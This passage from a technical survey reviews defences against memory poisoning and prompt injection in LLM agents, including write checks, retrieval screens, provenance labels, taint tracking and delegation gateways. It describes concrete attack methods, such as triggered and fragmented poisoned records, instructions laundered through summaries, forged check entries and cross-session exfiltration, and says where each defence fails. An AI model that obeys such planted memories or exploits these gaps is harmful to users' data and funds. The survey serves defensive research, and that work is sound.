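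This may help explain why the middle level did poorly. It let in at least 70 per cent of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whichever memory system they targeted. The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist, rejects anything that looks likely to redirect messages or leak information, and has a second model check whether an attack has fooled the first. It let in an average of 15 per cent of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, it let in 77 per cent, so the defence depends on a capable judge.

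Torres and colleagues also added a screen at retrieval, in which a model drops memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from an untrusted source. Combining this screen with the strictest write check cut the average attack success rate to below 12 per cent on the three stronger models and to 20 per cent on Llama. The effect on ordinary work was slight; for agents using A-MEM, scores for how closely answers matched the reference answers fell by at most a few hundredths.

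The AM-Sentry test is one of the few that report both attack success and utility for the same defence, and the results are good. But the attackers didn't know about AM-Sentry, the researchers chose the weights in its formulas by intuition, and the utility test covered only one simulated working week. An attacker who read the paper could get an instruction past at least the middle level of the defence by presenting it as a change of contact details.

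### Records that do harm only together or on a trigger

A write check usually judges one entry at a time, so an attacker may try to spread harmful content over several. Gao and colleagues tested this with their MemPoison benchmark, using 1,227 hand-checked cases, three types of memory and ten models. Some cases plant one false record, such as a claim that a company's software has moved to the attacker's address. Others split the claim into plausible pieces: that there are two environments, that the new one is faster, and that it has a particular address. A third group plants an instruction that applies only in a particular situation, such as to copy an outsider on the month-end financial report.

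The table shows how often the poisoned memory changed the agent's answer to the one the attacker wanted, for six of the 12 defences tested. The last column shows accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | Single record | Only in combination | Only on a trigger | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check on writes | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
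| Language model judges each write | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Prompt Guard, an injection detector | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 93.27% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time checks have an inherent weakness against records that become harmful only later. Their results support this better for records that are harmful in combination than for records that wait for a trigger. The consistency check cut the success of single records by 89 per cent and of combinations by only 56 per cent. But when a language model judged each write, success fell by about the same amount for single records (73 per cent) and triggered ones (75 per cent). Triggered attacks still succeeded more often, partly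 because their success rate was higher before the defence was added. A triggered record can also be plainly suspicious when it arrives, as with an instruction to copy an outsider in on a report at the end of the month.

By contrast, ranking by source reliability barely affected single or triggered records but cut the success of combinations by two thirds, more than any other individual defence in the table. An attack split into pieces usually needs the agent to retrieve all of them together, so pushing one piece down the ranking can be enough to stop it. Under write-time defences, 39 per cent of combinations were stored but never retrieved as a complete set. When the complete set was retrieved, the attack worked 84 per cent of the time.

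The combined defence, which checks writes, filters out unusual memories and adjusts the ranking, cut the overall attack success rate from 62.55 to 10.70 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than one point. However, the cases were fixed in advance, so the test included no attackers who adapted to the defence. Simple defences can also do harm. A standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability cut accuracy without an attack from 94 to 61 per cent and still let 59 per cent of attacks succeed. It gave reasonable results only after the researchers adjusted it.

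The consistency check also qualifies Karunanidhi's finding. A filter that examines only the new sentence can't determine that the user has 20 playlists, but a check that compares the sentence with existing memories can detect the contradiction, because in that experiment the true answer was already stored. A contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, though, and people's circumstances change. A check that always kept the older entry would stop the agent from learning a user's new address.

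### Comparing memories and ranking them by source

A check at retrieval can detect false entries that are already in the store. A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, does this by comparing retrieved memories and looking for any that depart from the consensus. If most records of similar tasks lead the agent to the same course of action and one leads to a different one, that record is suspect. Torres and colleagues object that this method doesn't suit a store of facts, because separate facts don't contain lines of reasoning to compare.

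Consensus also needs enough legitimate entries. It can't help when the planted entry is the only one on its subject, and it may do harm when the attacker's content has spread through the store, because each copy would count as further support for it.

Another method ranks memories partly by source. Karunanidhi's product gives each entry a score of the form

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m) + w_t\,\tau(m) + \dots,$$

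where $\text{sim}(q,m)$ is the entry's similarity to the request and $\tau(m)$ is the trust in the channel it came through, 0 for outside material and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the remaining terms are equal, an outside entry outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

The product shipped with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, which made this margin 0.175. The false entries repeated the wording of the questions, so their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence, and the ranking made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. The table shows the agent's accuracy in three tests.

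| Test | No ranking by source | Shipped weights | Higher weight on source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false entries come from outside | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False entries among mostly harmless outside material | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the true evidence comes from outside | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The higher weight seemed to work until the true evidence also came from outside. Then none of that evidence reached the context for any of the 120 questions. The agent answered nearly all of them by saying it didn't know, which is better than a confident mistake, but the memory had become useless. The 70 per cent in the second test also makes the defence look better than it is, because the harmless outside material never contained an answer, so removing it took away distractions as well as the attack.

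The higher weight shut out all the honest evidence from outside but not all the false entries, which still filled 8.8 per cent of the retrieved context in the first test. The false entries presumably got through because the attacker had matched the wording of the questions.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries can come from outside material, rather than lowering that material's score, but didn't test this. To have any effect, the limit would have to be below three, because without a defence the three false entries for each question took exactly three of the 15 places. Even a limit of one would leave room for a false entry, and it would exclude most of the legitimate outside evidence. A limit would at least prevent the complete loss of evidence seen in the third test.

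### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most agents are rarely attacked, so nearly all the material a defence processes is harmless. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of using four simple defences on ordinary conversations. The test used 255 questions about five long conversations, with three runs for each defence. The same model acted as the agent and ran the defences that needed a model.

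| Defence | Harmless items blocked | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases | 0% | 0% | +0.7 |
| Check that the user was the source | 0% | 0% | +0.8 |
| Model looks for suspicious messages before storage | 0.4% | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Model looks for untrustworthy memories at retrieval | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.6 |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the test could easily have missed a drop of one or two points. The gain of 4.7 points is probably due to chance, because blocking a message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards, and this can move the score at random. Accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with the source check on, even though the check never blocked anything. The absence of false alarms from the source check isn't evidence that it avoids them, because the test treated every message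 as coming from the user.

The retrieval check withheld 2.2 per cent of retrieved memories, but because the system retrieves ten for each question, 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. If errors were independent, that figure would have been about 20 per cent. An annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories, with the author deciding four unclear cases. The content justified withholding only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of these errors.

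The check judged each memory as a short, isolated statement, without seeing the question or the original message. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens and remains untested. Running all four defences together added 4.5 per cent to the token count and did not measurably reduce accuracy. Stronger defences may well reduce performance more. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent.

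A defence's effect on accuracy is hard to measure correctly. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the retrieval check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. But the agent also ran on a different model in that test, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### Approval, expiry and rollback

A final check can stop the agent just before it acts on a memory. The simplest check is to ask the user to approve the action. Zha and Wang's RTW-A includes such a rule and did well when tested as a whole, but that result doesn't show how much user approval contributed. Bhowmik didn't test any check at this stage.

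Users can also approve what enters the store, but a "yes" in the chat isn't enough. In MPBench, OpenClaw and Hermes usually stored a hidden command that took effect when the user said "yes" to something else. A useful approval request would have to come from the harness, outside the conversation, and show the exact entry and its source. Users who see many such requests may still approve them out of habit. Zhang and colleagues showed that asking the agent for a report can expose an attack, but they didn't show whether people would notice the entry and remove it.

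Expiry limits how long a planted entry can do harm. In the earlier example of an entry with a one-in-ten chance of changing the agent's behaviour in each session, deleting it after five sessions instead of 20 would cut the chance of any effect from 88 to 41 per cent. But expiry would also delete the user's real preferences, and an agent that obeys the entry may write a new record of having done so, which would expire later than the original. Karunanidhi's scoring formula includes a term that lowers the rank of older memories, but the experiments don't measure its effect separately.

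Rollback restores the store to an earlier state. The closest thing to a test of it is OpenClaw's sandbox, which in effect rolls back the instruction file after every session. Karunanidhi also restored a poisoned store exactly, using a list of the false entries' identifiers recorded while planting them. A user who discovers an attack weeks later has no such list. Restoring a copy from before the attack would remove everything the agent has learned since, and deleting only the original entry would leave behind any entries derived from it. To remove the false entries and keep the honest ones, the harness would need a record of where each entry came from and which later entries used it.

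## What can be proved about tracking where memories came from

A record of where each memory came from would help users clean up after an attack, and could also let a harness refuse to act on a stranger's claim, however convincing it looks. Several papers from 2026 try to prove that agents need such a record, or that having one is enough. Each proof rests on assumptions, some of which can easily fail in real deployments.

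### What a filter cannot know

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) argues that a filter can't guarantee safety by examining text alone. The filter in the proof is a function $f(m, q)$ that takes a stored entry $m$ and the current question $q$, and returns 1 to admit the entry or 0 to drop it. It is deterministic, so the same entry and question always give the same result, and it uses only their content. According to the theorem, an attacker who knows the system and has unlimited resources can always find a harmful entry $m^*$ for which $f(m^*, q) = 1$.

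The proof assumes that for any question and any similarity threshold, there is some fluent text whose embedding is at least that similar to the question's. This is almost guaranteed for a real question, since the question's own text has a similarity of 1 with itself. The attacker writes a fluent passage on the question's subject that is similar enough for the system to retrieve, then adds one false claim. In a long passage, one extra sentence barely changes the embedding, so the passage's similarity stays above the threshold.

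This shows only that the entry passes a similarity test, not that it passes every possible test. A filter that rejected all text would be deterministic and safe, though useless, so the theorem is false as stated. A simpler argument, which needs no assumption about embeddings, supports its main point. Suppose the sentence "send invoices to this address as well" could come from the user or from a stranger's email. A filter that checks only the sentence must treat both cases alike, so it either rejects the user's instruction or accepts the attacker's.

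Both arguments concern the worst case. Even if a harmful entry could pass the filter, a real attacker might not find it, especially one who sends a single email and never sees the result. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that compare an entry with other memories, or defences that make random choices. Sharma concludes that a defence needs to record an entry's provenance when the entry is written. That doesn't quite follow, because one half of SMSR gets its guarantee from random sampling and would work without such a record if something else limited the number of harmful entries.

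### A guarantee that depends on counting

The other half of SMSR is a signature on each memory entry. When the agent stores an entry, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, the system drops any entry without a valid code. This stopped every attack in which someone wrote to the database without the key. It does not stop an attack through a stranger's email, because the agent itself stores the email's content and the server signs that entry like any other.

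Random sampling is meant to handle poisoned entries that have valid signatures. The system retrieves the $m$ entries most similar to the question and answers the question $n$ times, each time with $k$ entries drawn at random from the $m$. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If $t$ of the $m$ entries are poisoned, the chance that a given run includes none of them is

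$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

Sharma assumes the worst, that every run with a poisoned entry goes wrong. For an odd $n$, the chance of a malicious majority is then at most

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-p)^i p^{\,n-i}.$$

With a pool of 20 entries, one of them poisoned, and five runs of five entries each, $p$ is 0.75 and $\delta$ is 10.4 per cent. $\delta$ rises to 40.2 per cent with two poisoned entries and 68.4 per cent with three. Keeping $\delta$ at or below 10 per cent requires a pool of 21 entries for one poisoned entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. The bound covers only outright majorities, and the proof doesn't address the tie that occurs when the five runs split 2–2–1 among the three labels.

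In 450 trials with one poisoned entry in a pool of 20, the attack succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time, within the bound. In a more realistic test, where the attacker used ordinary queries and the agent wrote the poisoned entry itself, SMSR cut the success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent. A version of A-MemGuard, which has no formal guarantee, did at least as well in the first test, where the attack succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time against it.

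Sampling treats honest entries the same way as poisoned ones. If only one entry in a pool of 20 contains the true answer, that entry also has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in most of the runs. Sharma reports that accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90 to 85 per cent, but the store in the main tests held 10 genuine entries, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for the larger store. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one. The test scenarios specified which answers were correct and which were malicious, but Sharma doesn't explain how a judge would know this in ordinary use.

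The limit on poisoned entries is the assumption most likely to fail. Sharma suggests enforcing it with write quotas and duplicate detection. But a stranger can send several differently worded emails, and in MemoryDojo, agents copied planted content into new entries in later sessions. A quota on the attacker wouldn't cover those copies, because the agent wrote them.

### Labels and who may raise them

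Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels data and restricts what the labelled data may influence. It doesn't need a limit on how many entries are poisoned. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) sets out the two standard pairs of labels. Trusted and untrusted describe integrity, which matters when an attacker wants to influence an action, while public and secret describe confidentiality, which matters when an attacker wants to steal information.

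When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least trusted. If $I$ is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data, something derived from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets

$$I(z) = \min\big(I(x_1), \dots, I(x_n)\big).$$

Each tool then has a minimum $I$. A payment tool might require $I = 1$ for the account number, so the harness would refuse to pay an account whose number came from a stranger's email.

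Decisions need labels too. Suppose an agent plans to pay a genuine supplier if an email confirms that the goods have arrived. The account number and the amount are trusted, but whoever wrote the email controls whether the payment happens. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) therefore adds the label of a condition to every step that depends on that condition. The payment then counts as untrusted, so the harness refuses it.

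Combining data can lower its trust label but never raise it, so an agent with no other way to raise labels couldn't act on most outside information. Usually, only a party who is already trusted may raise a label. For example, a user can raise the label on an account number by confirming it, but the sender of an email can't raise the email's label by writing that the finance department has approved it.

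CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in March 2025, applies these ideas within a single session. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any emails or web pages reach it. A quarantined model, which is not allowed to change the program, extracts values from the outside material. Each value carries a record of its source and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy about which values it accepts. Simon Willison proposed this separation of the two models in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

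CaMeL's protection depends on correct policies for every tool. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, points out that it also depends on clean memory. An agent that keeps notes on what it reads will probably break that assumption before long.

Girrens and Wang's design, SPA, extends the separation to later requests. The harness stores each result with its label, shows the planning model only a description of the result, and restores the label when a later plan uses it. No attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark, and 0.2 per cent succeeded on a longer version in which later requests reuse earlier results. But enforcing the labels cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on the original benchmark and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on the longer version. Many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information, and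 SPA rejects plans that do so.

SPA's design also relies on the user's requests being trustworthy. This assumption already fails for the "summarise with AI" buttons that Microsoft's researchers studied on some companies' websites, because the company wrote part of the request that the visitor sends.

### How a summary loses its label

Louck gives an example in which an agent reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent paraphrases the page and saves the result as a note. Weeks later the user asks about backups, the note returns to the context, and the agent sends the list.

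The table compares a harness that labels each entry by its writer with one that labels it by its sources.

| Event | Label by writer | Label by sources |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent saves its note | Trusted, because the agent wrote it | $\min(1, 0) = 0$, untrusted |
| The note returns weeks later | Trusted | Untrusted |
| The agent tries to send the list | Allowed | Refused |

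The two harnesses differ only when the agent saves the note. The second harness uses taint tracking. The note combines the user's trusted request with the untrusted page, so it keeps the page's label. A signature would not have helped the first harness, since the agent really did write the note.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, used a small simulation to measure the effect of keeping the label. The memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses, and weights each new claim by a reliability $r$. $r$ is the lower of two scores, one for the source and one for how confidently the claim is worded, so confident wording can't raise a claim's reliability above its source's score.

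The attack succeeded in 100 per cent of cases when poisoned content arrived through a trusted tool and took on the tool's score, and in none when the content kept the score of its original source. Singh assigned the scores directly and did not build the taint tracking, so the experiment shows how much correct scores help but not how a harness would get them.

The same rule also blocks true information. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a source with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent. Singh's update formula helps explain this. If only two values are possible, each new claim for one of them multiplies its odds by

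$$\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 0.5$ a claim has no effect, and below that it lowers the odds assigned to it. A score of 0.2 divides those odds by four each time someone repeats the claim, which is why even 50 false claims failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. But a true correction from a low-scoring source also becomes less believable each time someone repeats it.

The protection holds only for sources that score 0.5 or lower, and Singh found that it failed above about 0.55. The most likely mistake in a real deployment is giving a high score to a tool that is usually reliable but sometimes returns text written by outsiders.

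### Estimating which memories mattered

A harness can't see which parts of its context a model used to write a note. The safe rule is to treat every item in the context as a source, but untrusted labels then spread quickly. Suppose 5 per cent of stored notes are untrusted and each session retrieves ten notes at random. About 40 per cent of sessions will include at least one untrusted note, and everything the agent writes in those sessions will become untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every label ends up covering everything and becomes uninformative. It suggests labels that estimate how much of a source an output contains, and narrower labels for material such as signed documentation.

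Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to label only the notes that untrusted text really influenced. Their system signs each entry and links it to the memories that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for how much the older memory contributed. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so higher numbers are less safe. A new entry $c$ gets the least safe level among the memories that contributed more than a threshold $\tau$:

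$$T(c) = \max_{p \,:\, w(p,c) > \tau} T(p).$$

Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain of links connects an untrusted entry to a later one, and every link's weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the later entry is also untrusted, because each link passes the untrusted label to the next entry. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights will exceed $\tau$. In one of the paper's test schedules, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the previous one, so the fourth weighs 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With $\tau = 0.3$, the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth.

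MemLineage can give every memory in the context full weight, which avoids such gaps but brings back label explosion. It can also ask a second model to estimate the weights, but that model has to read the attacker's text. If the second model rates every link below the threshold, MemLineage marks the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou added protections against text written to mislead the second model, and note that a cautious deployment could instead treat such entries as untrusted, which would cause more false alarms. Their guarantee is most likely to fail because the attribution misses the influence at one step.

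In the main tests, which used scripted behaviour instead of real models, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, whereas signatures alone stopped one. In a separate test of six banking cases on a deliberately vulnerable set-up, attacks succeeded in all six with signatures alone and in none with MemLineage.

### Authority that follows the channel

Louck's own design uses a monitor outside the model to label each memory by the channel through which it arrived, instead of estimating influence. The label determines what the memory may do. Text from the user or a trusted tool can drive consequential actions such as payments, but outside text can't. Anything derived from outside text keeps the outside label, and a tool's output is trusted no more than its input.

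An untrusted value can still lead to a payment if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm it. The user can also give one-time approval for that exact payment. Several planted entries that agree with each other don't count as confirmation.

Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small formal model can reach. The model has three memory slots and up to two sessions, and it requires two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no outside text caused a consequential action without confirmation or approval. When Louck turned off the labelling, the checker found a violation. It also checked that no single step could turn a safe state into an unsafe one, even from states the model can't reach. Louck argues by hand that this reasoning doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions, so the extension to stores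 of any size isn't fully machine-checked.

In the formal model, paraphrasing an entry changes its text and links but not its recorded origin. When a real agent paraphrases an entry, it writes a new note, and the harness has to determine where the content came from. The proof therefore assumes that the origin label survives this step, which is where the label was lost in the backup example. MemLineage estimates the origin and can get it wrong. Louck's design requires the monitor to have the correct origin, and the safe way to meet that requirement is again to treat everything in the context as a source.

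In tests on eight models, laundered attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time against Louck's imitation of a lineage defence and never against the new design. The imitation trusted an entry when its history was unclear, as MemLineage does by default. A stricter version of the imitation, tested on three models, blocked all attacks that relied on the agent's own summaries, but 74 per cent of attacks succeeded when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text.

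Louck reports no loss of legitimate actions, whereas losses were heavy in SPA and in Singh's simulation. But Louck's result counts only actions that trusted sources had confirmed. All other legitimate actions needed the user's approval, and Louck didn't measure how often that would happen in practice.

The guarantee depends on correct channel labels. Companies are likely to get these wrong for internal systems that contain text from outside. A company might reasonably list its support-ticket software as a trusted tool, although customers write the tickets. Requiring a second source to confirm outside values limits the damage, but it doesn't help if the monitor has labelled the ticket's text as trusted.

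### When the writer is genuine and the claim is false

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, object that a signature shows who wrote a memory entry but not whether the entry is true. They study forged entries for safety checks the agent never did, such as validating the source of a medical record. If the agent believes the entry, it skips the check. The forged entry has a valid signature because the attacker controls a plugin that is allowed to write to memory.

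In their tests, signing gave no protection. With reworded forgeries, the agent wrongly skipped the check 99 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and 44 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, about as often as with no defence.

One solution is to keep a separate log of the checks the agent has actually carried out. Only the trusted software that performs the checks can write to the log, and each entry contains an authentication code computed with a secret key and the previous entry's code, so tampering breaks the chain. When the agent tries to skip a check, the harness looks for an entry showing that the same check ran on the same item. If it finds none, it runs the check.

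With this log, attacks using reworded forgeries never succeeded in 300 trials per model, and the defence never stopped an agent from skipping a check when the log supported doing so. Both results follow almost directly from the rule, so the tests mainly confirm that the implementation works. It is more informative to compare the defence with repeating every check, which also stopped every attack but removed all the time that agents legitimately save by remembering earlier checks.

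The log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and in a large deployment they will probably miss some. Entries also don't expire, so a check from January would still count in June even if the source had changed. As Rahman and Kim describe it, an entry records which check ran and on what, but not the result, so a source that failed validation could apparently skip validation the next time.

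The log also can't verify claims about anything but the agent's own actions. If an attacker plants a note that the office login page has moved, the agent has no execution record to check it against. Labels recording a memory's origin can't verify the claim either, since a trusted colleague and a stranger can each be right or wrong about the login page.

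## Limiting what a delegated agent can do and checking what it reports

When one agent delegates a task to another, the system has to limit what the second agent can do and decide how much to trust its reports. Permissions can limit an agent's actions even after an attacker has fooled it, but they protect much less against false reports.

### Whose authority an action carries

Tallam's argument for careful authorization applies even when nobody attacks the agents. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. An orchestrator splits the job into searches for financial records, legal annexes and a memo from the review committee. The search agent can open the records and the annexes, but not the committee's workspace, where the memo is. Another agent combines the results for the analyst.

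Every agent here is honest, but the system must still check whether the orchestrator may delegate each search. The timing of the check also matters, because a permission that was valid when the job began may lapse before it ends. If an administrator withdraws a permission but the agent's access token stays valid for another minute, an agent that makes five calls a second can make 300 more. A token limited to ten uses would allow at most ten. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that, for this reason, supports limiting a token's uses rather than its lifetime.

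Tallam also reports three failures that involved no attacker, all on one production platform. In one, the software couldn't tie a user's session to a particular workspace and silently fell back to global access. In another, it reported that it had tied the session to the workspace when it hadn't, so users believed they were working inside a restricted area. The engineers fixed both by making such requests fail. Three cases from one platform are too few to estimate how often these mistakes happen.

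However, correct permissions don't stop a permitted agent from giving a false answer. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, every agent had permission to read the folder with the forged records and to answer the question, so a permission check would have caught none of the errors. Tallam accepts that injected content can subvert even a system with perfect authorization. Correct permissions can even contribute to a misleading answer, because the analyst won't know that the memo is missing if the agent that combines the results presents them as complete.

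### Passing on less at each step

The basic rule for delegation is that a sub-agent receives only the permissions that its delegator holds and its own role needs:

$$P_{\text{sub-agent}} = P_{\text{delegator}} \cap P_{\text{role}}.$$

For example, a user asks an orchestrator to check the mailbox for replies from customers with overdue invoices, then chase those customers for payment. The user can read and delete mail, read the accounts, write to outsiders and make payments. The orchestrator uses a mail agent and a billing agent.

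| Agent | Its role allows | Its delegator holds | It receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read mail, read accounts, write to outsiders | All five permissions | Read mail, read accounts, write to outsiders |
| Mail agent | Read mail, delete mail | Read mail, read accounts, write to outsiders | Read mail |
| Billing agent | Read accounts, write to outsiders, make payments | Read mail, read accounts, write to outsiders | Read accounts, write to outsiders |

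If a hostile email fools the mail agent, that agent can't delete anything or write to anyone. If the false instruction reaches the billing agent, the harness blocks the payment, because the orchestrator had no permission to pay and so couldn't grant it to another agent. In the ServiceNow attack, by contrast, the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task.

However, the rule requires the orchestrator to hold every permission that any of its sub-agents needs, which makes it the best target for an attacker. Narrow roles also cause failures when a task needs something that nobody foresaw.

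### Harmless permissions that leak data together

Narrowing each agent's permissions still leaves at least one serious leak. A hostile email could get the mail agent to include a confidential message in its report. If the orchestrator then copies the report into its brief for the billing agent, the billing agent could send the message to the attacker. Neither agent would have exceeded its permissions, because the mail agent is allowed to read mail and the billing agent is allowed to write to outsiders.

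To stop this, the harness has to record what the agents have done and check each new action against that record. For example, it could block every agent from writing to outsiders once any agent has read private mail. The rule has to cover the whole session, since giving the two permissions to different agents didn't prevent the leak.

The rule also stops the job the user asked for, because the billing agent is supposed to write to customers after the mail agent has checked for replies. Taint tracking could allow those messages if private mail hadn't influenced them, but the harness would have to know what influenced each message. Forbidding a combination of actions is cruder, but it requires only a list of past actions.

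### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines narrowing with rules about combinations in a design called the Agentic Principal Chain. Every tool call passes through a gateway outside the model, which allows the call only if it meets six conditions:

- The agent has a verified identity and a place in the chain of delegation.
- The action is within the agent's narrowed permissions, doesn't complete a forbidden combination, and fits the remaining budget. The budget limits such things as the number of delegation steps and irreversible actions.
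- The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse a request from another session.
- If the action would have a high impact, it has a single-use approval for that exact action and its parameters.
- The gateway can record the action in a log that reveals tampering. If the log is unavailable, the gateway refuses the action.
- The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

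Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. One of them, *Blast Radius Monotonicity*, states that the set of resources a compromised agent can reach never grows from one step of delegation to the next, because permissions and budgets can only stay the same or shrink, and each sub-agent inherits what its delegator has already spent. The set doesn't have to shrink, so the theorem guarantees little if every role has broad permissions. It also covers only a single chain of delegation. Several sub-agents could each stay within their limits and still do more damage together than one could, unless they all draw on a shared budget.

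*Composition Soundness* concerns harmful outcomes that, like the mail leak, require two types of action. If the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one necessary pair for every such outcome, and the gateway checks actions one at a time, then no sequence of allowed actions can produce any of those outcomes. If the gateway instead checked two agents' actions simultaneously, both could pass before it had recorded either one.

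This second theorem, that a complete and properly enforced list of dangerous pairs prevents them, nearly restates its assumption. The difficult part is writing the list. Muruaga's configuration for office work sorts 32 tools into eight types of action and forbids seven of the 28 possible pairs. It also forbids eight longer sequences, such as reading a document, writing its contents elsewhere and then sending that copy to a colleague. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in one benchmark, the success rate of data theft rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent.

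A user's declared purpose can also lift the ban on a pair if the task needs both actions. That would let the billing agent write to customers, but it would remove this protection against the mail leak. The ban on longer sequences and the approval requirement would still apply.

### What the tests of the chain measured

The table shows how often attacks succeeded in Muruaga's tests.

| Benchmark and type of attack | No defence | Principal chain |
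|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, Muruaga checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool call, without running a model. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model. The results therefore don't depend on the model recognising an attack, which is an advantage over most tests of detectors. But a real attacker could mix hostile and legitimate calls over many turns, or adapt after a refusal, and the AgentDojo test included neither tactic.

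The rate for direct harm is high because these attacks use a single permitted action with harmful parameters, such as a payment to the wrong account, a gap that Muruaga acknowledges. The false preference about invoices works the same way, because the agent is allowed to send invoices and the harm comes from the extra recipient. Requiring approval might catch such a case, but only if the action counts as high-impact and the user notices the address.

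Other failures occurred because the tool categories were too crude. In AgentDojo, 12 of the 18 successful attacks created a calendar event during a task that legitimately needed to write something. In Agent Security Bench, the attacks that still succeeded used two tools named for exporting and exfiltrating data, which the configuration had classed as write tools.

The checks took well under a millisecond, but they blocked some legitimate work. Over 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave those approvals. A real person would need time to read the requests and might approve a bad one.

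None of these benchmarks really tests delegation. Cai and colleagues point out that AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench test single agents. Progent, an existing system for restricting an agent's tools, also stopped every attack in a comparison on AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks. The case for tracking a whole chain therefore rests on 99 scenarios that Muruaga wrote, with chains of two to eight steps. All 99 gave the expected result, which confirms that the program follows its rules.

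Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the defence, and 23 failed. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another. The design assumes that an attacker can't act across sessions, and it starts each session with an empty history. That is a poor assumption for an agent with long-term memory. The mail agent could save a confidential message in a note today, and the billing agent could send it out next week without completing a forbidden pair. To prevent this, the harness would have to keep its record of past actions between sessions, or label the note as private and enforce that label in later sessions.

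### A registry for new sub-agents

Cai and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard for harnesses such as OpenClaw, called the Agent Capability Registry. When a parent agent creates a sub-agent, the registry records the sub-agent's permissions. The parent can't grant a permission it doesn't hold, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. The harness checks every tool call against the registry, so text that reaches the sub-agent later can mislead it but can't give it new tools.

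The registry would have prevented the attack in which one sub-agent shut down another that was tracking the price of Bitcoin. Under its rules, only a parent may stop its sub-agents. If another sub-agent tries, the harness requires confirmation from their shared parent. This confirmation offers little protection if the hostile instruction came from the parent's context.

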